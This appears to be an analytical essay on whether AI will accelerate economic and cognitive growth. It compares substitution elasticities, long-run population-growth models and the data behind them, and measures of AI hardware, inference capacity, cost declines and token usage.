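Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, so making it free and unlimited would add less than 1 per cent to output. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at about a third of the economy, and automating all of it would add about 19 per cent. That gain depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5 it is 50 per cent, and at 0.75 output more than triples. The calculation also leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If they moved to the tasks that still need people, more of that work would get done and the gain would be larger.

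Jones and Tonetti support their figure of 0.3 with two kinds of evidence. First, many studies have measured how firms substitute machinery for labour, and most find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. These should overstate the elasticity between tasks, because they include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. Second, the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers rose from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent while computing power multiplied. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, their share should have grown. But this evidence concerns machines that could not do most cognitive tasks on their own. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) makes a similar point about estimates from manufacturing plants, which describe traditional machinery, not AI.

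Checking is a likely weak link in thinking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of getting AI to do a task is falling much faster than the cost of having a person verify the result. If a person needs ten minutes to check an hour's worth of AI work, six AI workers keep one checker busy. Once everyone available is checking, verified AI work can grow only as fast as the number of checkers or the speed of checking. Having AI systems check each other would relieve the shortage, but Catalini and colleagues warn that systems with the same blind spots would give false confidence.

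MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research needs laboratories and experiments as well as thought, but argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could raise it even if medicine made no progress. They also expect abundant thinking to make each experiment more informative and to replace some experiments with simulations. The averaging argument is sound for fields whose results are useful on their own, but weaker where a result is useful only when combined with something slow, as when a computer-designed drug has to go through trials in patients.

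### Three ways to combine people and AI

*Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) divides production into physical action, supplied by muscles and machines, and the instructions that direct it, supplied by human minds and software. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) combines the instructions from both sources into a single "cognitive input", using the same constant-elasticity formula as above. Output then depends on this input and on physical capital, and neither can replace the other.

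They distinguish three cases. The table combines them with the growth formula, on the assumption that AI work keeps growing faster than human work.

| Case | Role of AI | Growth of the cognitive input | Eventual limit on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Helps people but cannot replace them (ρ below 0) | Slows towards the human rate | Human thinking |
| Partial automation | Does some essential tasks alone | Rises, then falls back towards the human rate | Human thinking on the remaining tasks |
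| Full automation | Can do every essential task (ρ above 0) | Rises towards AI's rate | Computers, robots and other physical capital |

Output is still limited even under full automation. Growiec and colleagues expect that once human thinking is no longer scarce, physical capital, including the computers that AI needs, will hold growth back.

The growth rate is most misleading when automation is partial, because it can rise steeply and then fall back. Suppose that AI can do half of all thinking tasks as well as people can, that the other half need a person, and that the tasks combine with a ρ of −1. The starting point is again a billion people and 7 million AI equivalents. At first, AI takes over work in its half and people move to the other half, so each AI equivalent adds as much to the total as an extra person would, as if ρ were 1. The total's growth rate reaches 77 per cent after 3.3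 years, when AI is doing all the work in its half and nobody is left to move. After that, extra AI only adds work on tasks that AI already covers, and growth falls to 29 per cent after one more year and 9 per cent after two, on its way back to 2 per cent.

If AI could do 95 per cent of the tasks, the same turning point would come after 5.2 years, with growth at 145 per cent. For the first three years, an observer could not tell from the growth rate alone whether AI could do half, 95 per cent or all of the tasks.

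### Does ρ rise as AI covers more tasks?

The example suggests that ρ, measured across all thinking, depends on which tasks AI can do and how much AI work there already is. Growiec takes this view in his post *The Hardware-Software Framework*. Software can replace human thought within a task, but the two remain complements in aggregate because some essential tasks still need people. He expects them to become substitutes when AI can do every essential cognitive task.

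Trammell and Korinek describe how substitution could increase without a sudden advance in AI. They put ρ between capital and labour at zero or below today. Suppose a machine that can do all human work is technically possible but too expensive to be worth building. As other capital accumulates and wages rise, building it eventually becomes worthwhile. Firms can then add either a worker or a machine, and the two are perfect substitutes at the margin. If the machine could do only part of the work, automation would be partial, and substitution could become harder again after the initial boom.

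How long the last human tasks survive therefore matters most if machines improve quickly. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if machines improve at the pace typical of American business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In that case, it makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether 3 per cent of tasks stay human for ever or machines eventually take over all of them. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and simulated income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

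Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to the two groups' views on weak links. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation sooner than Jones does, and forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The dispute is therefore partly about when automation will happen, and knowing today's value of ρ would not settle that.

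*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how the American economy might change by 2030 as AI automates more cognitive work. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), GDP is 1.6 per cent larger than it would be without AI if AI does 4 per cent of tasks, 8.3 per cent larger if it does 12 per cent, and 32 per cent larger if it does nearly a third. The share of tasks AI does rises about eightfold across the scenarios, and the GDP gain rises twentyfold. The larger share is not the only reason the gain grows, because AI mostly replaces workers in the two larger scenarios. The scenarios are assumptions about the future, not measurements of substitution.

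Existing measurements conflict on whether software substitutes for human labour or complements it. Aum and Shin, in *Is software eating the world*, separated software from other equipment in data from Korean firms and found that software substituted for labour, while other equipment complemented it. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 dissertation by Jabłońska that found software had complemented human cognitive work over recent decades. Some modellers simply choose a value for the degree of substitution, as in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026).

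| Inputs | Elasticity (σ) | ρ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, US economy | 0.3 | −2.3 | Assumed by Jones and Tonetti, with supporting evidence |
| Equipment and labour, Korea | 0.6 | −0.7 | Estimated by Aum and Shin |
| Software and labour, Korea | 1.6 | 0.4 | Estimated by Aum and Shin |
| AI capital and labour | 2 | 0.5 | Assumed in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* |

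None of these is an estimate of ρ between human thinking and today's AI agents. Even with suitable data, the estimate may depend on the method. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports an elasticity of substitution between computing and labour in AI research of 2.58 with one specification and about zero with another.

Spending offers a more direct test. If prices reflect what each input contributes, then s ÷ (1 − s) equals spending on AI work divided by spending on human thinking, and

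ρ = growth of the spending ratio ÷ growth of the quantity ratio

with both growth rates measured as slopes of the logarithm. Suppose that AI work grows 4.6-fold in a year, human work grows by 2 per cent, and spending on AI doubles relative to pay for human thinking. Then ρ is 0.69 ÷ 1.51, or about 0.46. If the spending ratio had stayed the same, ρ would be zero, and if it had fallen, ρ would be negative.

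Spending can rise just because more firms are trying AI for the first time, which would make ρ look too high. Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are keeping prices low to grow quickly, which would also distort the ratio. The test has to compare AI with human thinking, not with the whole economy. Under full automation, Growiec and colleagues expect AI software's share of all income to shrink towards zero, because the owners of scarce hardware would collect most of the gains. Human thinking's share would shrink even faster, so the ratio of AI software's share to human thinking's would keep rising.

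Wages and working hours could help distinguish partial automation from full automation. If weak links persist, people should move into the tasks that AI cannot do, and Growiec and colleagues expect pay for those tasks to rise sharply. If AI is taking over those tasks too, fewer of them should remain, and pay for each should fall towards the cost of having AI do it.

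## How fast was human thinking growing before AI?

We can't tell whether AI is speeding up civilisation's thinking without knowing how fast that thinking was growing already. Human cognitive capacity is the product of several factors:

capacity = people × share in thinking work × hours each × skill × tools

"Tools" here means how much more a person gets done in an hour with help from things such as writing, telephones and computers. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. For most of history, scholars can estimate little beyond population, so very long-run studies use population or total economic output as a stand-in.

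### More people, more ideas

An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. Kremer (1993) used this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* to explain why population growth would speed up. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use each invention. Better technology then feeds more people, who invent more.

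Write A for the level of technology, p for population and α (alpha) for a number between 0 and 1. With a fixed amount of land,

output = A × p^α

income per person = A × p^(α − 1)

Income per person falls as people crowd onto the land. Kremer follows Malthus in assuming that population grows until income is down to a fixed level, near subsistence. Better technology supports more people at that income, so

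growth of p = growth of A ÷ (1 − α)

If g is the inventiveness of the average person, technology grows at the rate g × p, and therefore

growth of p = g × p ÷ (1 − α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population. This corresponds to φ = 2 in the equation for Good's loop, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Kremer also tried a version, based on a proposal by Charles Jones, in which each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so growth still accelerates.

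Kremer's figures run from 125,000 people a million years BC to 5.3 billion in 1990. Average growth was 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and 0.073 per cent from then until 1600. It reached 2 per cent in the 1960s. Interpolating between his dates, population took about 1,100 years to go from 100 to 200 million, then 870 years to double again, then 305, 125 and 65. Across 37 periods, the best-fitting line was

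growth in per cent a year = 0.524 × population in billions

with an intercept close to zero. This line accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 per cent if longer periods get more weight. A good fit is less impressive when both quantities have shot up together, but Kremer points out that few other variables would do as well. The calendar year, for example, hardly helps to predict the growth rate.

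He also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania off from one another. By 1500, the larger a region's land area, and so presumably its initial population, the more advanced its technology was. Chance alone would produce that ranking once in 24 times. But four regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. Population density may not follow the same order, since estimates for Tasmania range from below mainland Australia's density to almost three times as high.

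### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

The same history can also look like long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits world output since 2 million BC with three exponential "modes", combined by a constant-elasticity formula.

| Mode | Doubling time | Growth a year | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BC |
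| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 |

World output has never doubled in 6.3 years. In Hanson's fit, the change from farming to industry is so gradual that the economy of 2000, which was doubling about every 15 years, was still partway through it. On that fit, growth should have risen after 2000, but output took 19 years to double (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*).

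Each of Hanson's growth modes grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Another jump of that size would shorten the doubling time to one to three weeks, though two past transitions are weak evidence for forecasting a third. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as either of its predecessors, the jump would have come in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson revised the paper in 2000.

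Roodman returned to smooth acceleration but added chance. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s is the rate of reinvestment and δ (delta) stands for steady gains or losses from outside the process. B is the scale effect. If B is zero, growth has no tendency to rise with output, and if B is positive, it does. Shocks carry forward, so an early plague can delay everything that follows. With data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which means that doubling output raises the first term by 46 per cent. Half of the simulated futures reach infinite output by 2047. Other choices of period and spacing for the data moved that date to between 2041 and 2060.

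Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output. In one of his simulations, an accelerating economy destroys its natural resources and collapses. The model underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and overestimates it by a widening margin since 1960. Independent random shocks should not produce such long runs of errors in the same direction.

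### How good are the ancient data?

These studies share population figures, so they are not independent tests. Kremer took most of his from the *Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones, 1978). DeLong (1998) built an output series on Kremer's figures, Hanson used DeLong's series, and Roodman used the *Atlas* directly.

Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021) argues that most of the figures for years before 1500 in McEvedy and Jones's atlas are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones admitted that they had almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and none for north-west Africa before the 19th century, yet they gave earlier totals for both. They gave 35 per cent of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000, and defended their world total for the year 1 partly by saying that it fitted an exponential curve.

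Kremer anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that guesses based on exponential growth would hide an acceleration rather than create one, and that three other datasets gave similar results. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because McEvedy and Jones deliberately kept their world totals close to earlier estimates. What We Owe the Future reviews six such datasets and describes the approach in all of them as "educated guess-work".

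In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), Ben Garfinkel concludes that the evidence fits a single jump around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a long acceleration. He traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. A detailed reply below the post accepts that an error of half in the population of the year 1 could remove the acceleration before 1500. Kremer's figures bear this out:

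| Population in the year 1 | Growth a year, 10,000 BC to 1 | Growth a year, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million (half as much again) | 0.042% | 0.034% |

The reply still favours smooth acceleration. That model needs fewer adjustable numbers than a series of jumps, and it fits the more reliable data after 1500, when the growth rate kept rising for centuries instead of settling at a new level.

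Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fits a curve in which population growth sped up slowly after 3000 BC, quadrupled in pace around 1700, and kept accelerating until about 2000. His early figures come from a database that also draws on McEvedy and Jones, so only the later part of the pattern is secure. Growth certainly accelerated between about 1700 and the 1960s, but nobody knows whether it had been accelerating for thousands of years before that. If it had, the slowdown since the 1960s is the exception and an acceleration driven by AI would be a return to the old pattern, but no such pattern exists if the Industrial Revolution was a single jump.

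### The break after 1960

Kremer's line implies that a population of 8.3 billion should grow by 4.3 per cent a year. The actual rate is about 0.9 per cent, less than half that of the 1960s. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, in which population became infinite in 2026, still best describes the first 290 years of the industrial era. But population has followed a different path for the past six decades.

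The main reason is that richer families chose to have fewer children. The United Nations estimates that women had about five children on average in the 1960s and have about 2.25 today. It expects population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Yakovenko's curve peaks much earlier, at 8.23 billion in 2030. The UN's count has already passed that level, though it runs slightly higher than the World Bank series he used.

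This change can explain why acceleration gave way to steady growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world output accelerated over the previous 10,000. Growth could accelerate while extra output led to more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. That feedback ended once extra output no longer led to more people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if new ideas get harder to find, even constant growth requires an exponentially growing population.

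American history does not fit this account perfectly. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing by about 1.7 per cent a year. More schooling and more researchers may have offset the slower population growth. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* also points out that past slowdowns have ended in bursts of innovation, so the present one need not be permanent.

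### Researchers, schooling and hours

The number of people doing research has grown much faster than population. Hanson quotes estimates by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price that the number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750 (2.3 per cent a year) and about every 15 years after that (4.7 per cent a year). In 1750 the world economy still took about a century to double, so science was a small, fast-growing part of a slow-growing economy, much as AI is now.

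Recent counts of researchers show slower growth than Price's figures for journals. UNESCO counted 7.8 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2013, 21 per cent more than in 2007. For 2018 it reported 8.9 million, 13.7 per cent more than in 2014. Both increases work out at just over 3 per cent a year, so research effort was growing at a steady rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 4 per cent is a little higher. Each researcher also seems to achieve less than before.

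Research is only a small part of thinking work. A broader guide is the share of American workers in professional and technical jobs, which rose from under 5 per cent in 1910 to about 23 per cent in 2000, according to Wyatt and Hecker's *Occupational changes during the 20th century* (2006). That is growth of about 1.8 per cent a year. But working hours fell. Huberman and Minns (2007) estimate that the average American working year shrank from about 3,100 hours in 1870 to under 1,900 in 2000, a fall of 0.4 per cent a year.

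Years of schooling are a rough measure of skill. Barro and Lee (2013) estimate that the average person aged 15 or over had a little over three years of schooling in 1950 and 7.8 in 2010. If each extra year raises a person's productivity by 10 per cent, a typical result from studies of pay, skill per person grew by about 0.8 per cent a year. With population growth added, the skill-weighted population is now growing by about 1.7 per cent a year, compared with 2.8 per cent in the 1960s.

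Years in school are an imperfect measure because pupils in different countries learn very different amounts in a year. Demographers have produced skill-adjusted estimates, and Shin describes a dispute over what they show. Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues credit the economic gains from a changing population mainly to education, while Kotschy and colleagues find that these gains depend on age structure and education together. The dispute affects forecasts for ageing countries, where schooling may still be rising while the number of workers falls.

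### Intelligence-test scores

People also became much better at intelligence tests during the 20th century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) combined results from nearly 4 million people in 31 countries and found that full-scale IQ scores rose by 0.28 points a year. Scores rose by 0.41 points a year on tests of abstract reasoning and by 0.21 on tests of acquired knowledge. The gains had become smaller in recent decades.

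In some countries the trend has reversed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that the test scores of Norwegian conscripts rose for men born up to around 1975 and then fell for those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, which rules out explanations based on which families had more children and points to changes in environment, such as schooling or how young people spend their time.

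IQ scores are a poor measure of how fast capacity grew, because the scale has no true zero. Taken literally, a gain of 0.28 points a year means the average person a century ago would score about 72 if today's average is 100, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. But people then ran railways and developed quantum mechanics, so a large part of the gain probably reflects greater familiarity with abstract puzzles, which schools and modern jobs encourage.

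Pay can be used to convert IQ gains roughly into skill. Some studies find that one extra IQ point goes with about 1 per cent higher pay. At that rate, the century's gains would have added about 0.3 per cent a year to skill. Much of that is already included in the figure for schooling, so adding both would count it twice.

### Computers and communications before AI

Tools grew far faster than anything else in the formula. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) adds up the capacity of 60 kinds of analogue and digital technology from 1986 to 2007. It measures all information in bytes after the best possible compression, so that a book can be compared with a hard disk.

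| Capacity | Growth a year, 1986–2007 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% |
| Stored information | 23% |
| Broadcasting | 6% |

Computing grew by nearly 50 per cent a year from 1986 to 1993, by about 80 per cent from 1993 to 2000, and by about 55 per cent from 2000 to 2007. An observer in 2000 would have seen a clear acceleration, but growth then slowed.

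Growth in computing of 58 per cent a year raises the amount people think by much less than that. One way to estimate the effect is to multiply computing's growth rate by the share of American business income that goes to computer owners, using that share as a guide to how much additional computing contributes. Jones and Tonetti put the share at between 3.0 and 4.3 per cent. In logarithmic terms, growth of 58 per cent is 46 per cent, so computers would have added between 1.4 and 2 percentage points a year to the growth of human thinking. This estimate is probably too high, since much of the installed capacity sat idle.

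| Factor | Growth a year | Place and period |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0%, falling to 0.9% | World, 1960s and now |
| Share in thinking work | 1.8% | United States, 1910–2000 |
| Hours per worker | −0.4% | United States, 1870–2000 |
| Skill, from schooling | 0.8% | World, 1950–2010 |
| Computing tools | At most 1.4 to 2.0% | World computing, American income shares |

Excluding tools, the factors add up to growth of about 3 per cent a year at today's rate of population growth, or about 4 per cent at the 1960s rate. Computers might raise today's figure to between 4 and 5 per cent. These estimates mix American and world data, and they count some skill twice because many people enter professional jobs through schooling. Such errors could change the total by a percentage point or two. Growth in human thinking is likely to slow further, since the share of people in thinking work cannot pass 100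 per cent and years of schooling cannot rise for ever.

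## How fast is machine thinking growing?

Machine thinking grows several-fold a year, compared with a few per cent for human thinking. No single data series measures machine thinking, so researchers track its components: the chips, the cost of getting a result from them, how much people use AI models, and how hard a task the models can do. These components change at very different rates, and most are not accelerating.

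| Component | Earlier | Latest | Is its growth rate rising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 6-fold a year (2023) | 2.5-fold a year (since 2024) | Fell, then roughly steady |
| Computing power of all AI chips | About 4-fold (2024) | 3-fold (2025), then 2.6-fold | Falling |
| Capacity to run agents | No comparable figure | 4.6-fold in a year (2026) | Unknown |
| Cost of a fixed level of performance | No comparable figure | Down 13-fold a year (since 2023) | Unknown |
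| Google's monthly tokens | 49-fold (to May 2025) | Under 7-fold (to May 2026) | Falling |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 points a year (from 2023) | 14 points a year (since September 2024) | Rose once, then steady |
| Freelance projects that AI can complete | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | Depends on the scale |

### More chips, but slower growth

The broadest measure of hardware is the total computing power of all AI chips sold so far, measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that this stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier.

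Growth in sales has slowed, which the average does not show. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 2023 surge came from demand after ChatGPT's launch and from a single product, Nvidia's H100. Manufacturers sold chips equivalent to about 91,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, of which the H100 and its close relative, the H200, made up 422,000.

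If we ignore chips that wear out, the growth rate of the stock, measured as the slope of the logarithm, is

growth of the stock = new chips per year ÷ stock

When sales growth slows, the stock's growth slows gradually. Suppose sales had long grown 6-fold a year and then began growing 2.5-fold a year. The stock would grow 3.9-fold in the first year after the change, 2.9-fold in the second and 2.6-fold in the third.

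The real stock has followed a similar path. Epoch AI's sales figures add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and the tripling in 2025 implies about 6.7 million at the end of 2024. The stock grew about 4-fold in 2024 and 3-fold in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold for the latest year. The 4-fold figure for 2024 is slightly too high because the sales data include chips from AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024 on.

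We don't yet know whether sales growth is still slowing. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between products, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend. The total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which would be 16-fold growth if it continued for a year.

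Two trends explain the figure of 2.5. The largest cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, and since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The improvement in chips began long before 2023. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

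Spending can't grow at 70 per cent a year for long. Epoch AI expects it to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. At the same growth rate, it would exceed today's world output within a decade. Hardware growth will have to slow unless chips start to improve faster or AI speeds up the economy.

Some of the chips sold are not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, but only 12 million were if it takes six. A constant delay wouldn't affect the growth rate, but the delay may be shrinking. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. If the whole industry had cut its delay from three months to nothing, the running stock would have had a one-time extra gain of 25 per cent.

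Much of the running hardware also does work that few people would call thinking. Outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025 went into choosing which posts and advertisements to show people. But the companies that build the leading language models are taking a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which was faster growth than the world total. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's AI computing and quadrupled theirs each year while the total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent of it within five years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the industry.

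### Why the capacity to run agents grew faster

In the year when the stock's computing power grew 2.6-fold, its capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. The difference comes from how language models use memory, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes in detail.

A model handles a request in two stages. First it processes all the tokens in the prompt at once, and its speed is limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. Then it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to fetch from memory the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and the "KV cache", a store of intermediate results for all the text so far. Speed at this stage is usually limited by how fast data can move.

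Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips can fetch them all in just under a thousandth of a second. One fetch is enough to write a token for every user being served, so it is more efficient to serve hundreds of users together. But each user needs a separate cache, which takes up about 0.28 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens of text and about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, which a long coding session can easily reach.

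For agents, the memory left after loading the model matters as much as arithmetic speed. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. Loading Kimi K2.6 would leave 140 gigabytes free, or 17.5 per chip. The GB200 rack has 13,400 gigabytes, and one copy of the model leaves 12,900 free, or 179 per chip. Each GB200 therefore has ten times as much room for users' caches as an H100, but does arithmetic only about two and a half times as fast. Operators can avoid part of the problem by linking several older servers, but the connections between servers are slower.

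Memory matters more as people give more work to agents. *AgentX InferenceXv3*, from the AI hardware testing firm SemiAnalysis, reports that agents now account for most commercial inference. Their long conversations fill the fast memory, so operators have to move part of the cache to slower storage.

The length of the text greatly affects how much the hardware can produce. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate if they ran only Kimi K2.6. It adjusted a theoretical model to match 111 test runs, in which the chips reached about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed.

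| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per request | Tokens written per second | Tokens read and written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Moving from the shortest requests to the longest cuts the number of tokens written 40-fold, but it cuts the total number of tokens read and written less than 3-fold. As work shifts from chatbots to agents, the number of tokens written could fall even while chips are used just as heavily.

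A growth rate of 4.6-fold for one year can't show acceleration, because we have no comparable rate for the year before. That rate may not last either. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory speed 4.1-fold. Inference needs both, so in the long run it can grow only as fast as whichever grows more slowly.

### The cost of a fixed result

Better software lets the same hardware do more. Researchers usually measure this by tracking the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, such as a score on a test. In a September 2026 study of five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, Epoch AI estimated that this cost had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. According to Epoch AI, the prices of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell that fast.

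Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. They used the largest collection so far of past and present costs of running benchmarks, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Part of the fall came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To exclude these effects, the researchers looked only at models that anyone can download and run, then divided the fall in those models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain of about 3-fold a year from better algorithms.

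In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, which might suggest acceleration, but Epoch AI doubted that they would last. The three studies cannot be combined into a trend because they used different tests and methods.

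These estimates may also be too high. Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* warns that distilled models do better on benchmarks than elsewhere and fail more easily on unfamiliar tasks. If a small model matches last year's best model on a benchmark but not at work, the cost of doing that work has fallen less than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

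The cost of running a model of fixed size falls much more slowly than the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, because small models keep catching up with older, larger ones. In April 2026, for example, the small model Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, just above the best model of March 2025. Gartner (2026) predicts that a trillion-parameter model will cost its provider over 90 per cent less to run in 2030 than in 2025, a fall of about 1.6-fold a year.

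Many users want the best model available, though, and that has become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. They link about half of the progress on a test of graduate-level science to higher spending. Agents also raise costs. Gartner estimates that they use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot.

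Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on AI tasks that cost $1 each. If it keeps buying the same kind of task and the cost falls 13-fold in a year, it can then get 13,000 tasks done a month. If it instead switches to the newest model and the cost per task triples, it gets only 333 done, though they may be much harder. The fall in cost therefore raises the amount of work AI can do, but how much more work people get depends on what they buy.

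### How much people use the models

Google has published comparable figures for three years. It says it processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, 480 trillion in May 2025 and 3,200 trillion in May 2026. The monthly total grew about 49-fold in the first year and just under 7-fold in the second. The growth rate therefore fell sharply, even though the absolute increase rose from 470 trillion to 2,720 trillion.

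The first year was unusual. Google had just begun showing AI summaries to everyone who searched in the United States, so the count started from a low base. Google also moved to reasoning models, which use many more tokens per answer. The extra tokens are useful work if they turn a wrong answer into a right one, but not if the short answer was already right.

This makes it hard to say whether growth in requests slowed too. If the average request used five times as many tokens in May 2025 as in May 2024, and that number then stayed flat, requests rose 10-fold in the first year and 7-fold in the second, so their growth slowed. If it used ten times as many, requests rose 5-fold and then 7-fold, so their growth sped up. Requests grew equally fast in both years if the growth factor for tokens per request was about 7.4 times as large in the first year as in the second. An increase that large is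 possible for reasoning models alone but less likely for Google as a whole, because many of its tokens presumably come from short search summaries.

Use may be growing faster outside Google. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, about four times Google's rate. By the same estimate, the total grows about 10-fold a year. The fastest growth is in small groups of heavy users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently doubled about every month. No large population could sustain that rate, which would mean about 4,000-fold growth in a year.

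If token use grows 10-fold a year while the hardware's capacity grows 3.4-fold, demand will eventually exceed supply. Epoch AI's calculation suggests that there was still spare capacity at the end of 2025. The world was processing about 5 billion tokens a second. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, they were writing about 560 million a second, while the newest chips could have written 20 billion a second with Kimi K2.6. Agents would quickly use up that spare capacity. If all the programmers who use AI every day used it as heavily as employees at Meta and Apple do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of text per request, the chips could supply only 500 million a second.

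AI chips seemed to be scarce by spring 2026. Their rental price had risen by about 30 per cent since the start of the year, and Anthropic had reduced customers' quotas at busy times. These signs suggest there was no large surplus, so the typical request probably uses a bigger model or a longer text than the calculation assumes. Training also uses many of the chips. Epoch AI stresses that nobody outside the companies knows which models produce the tokens.

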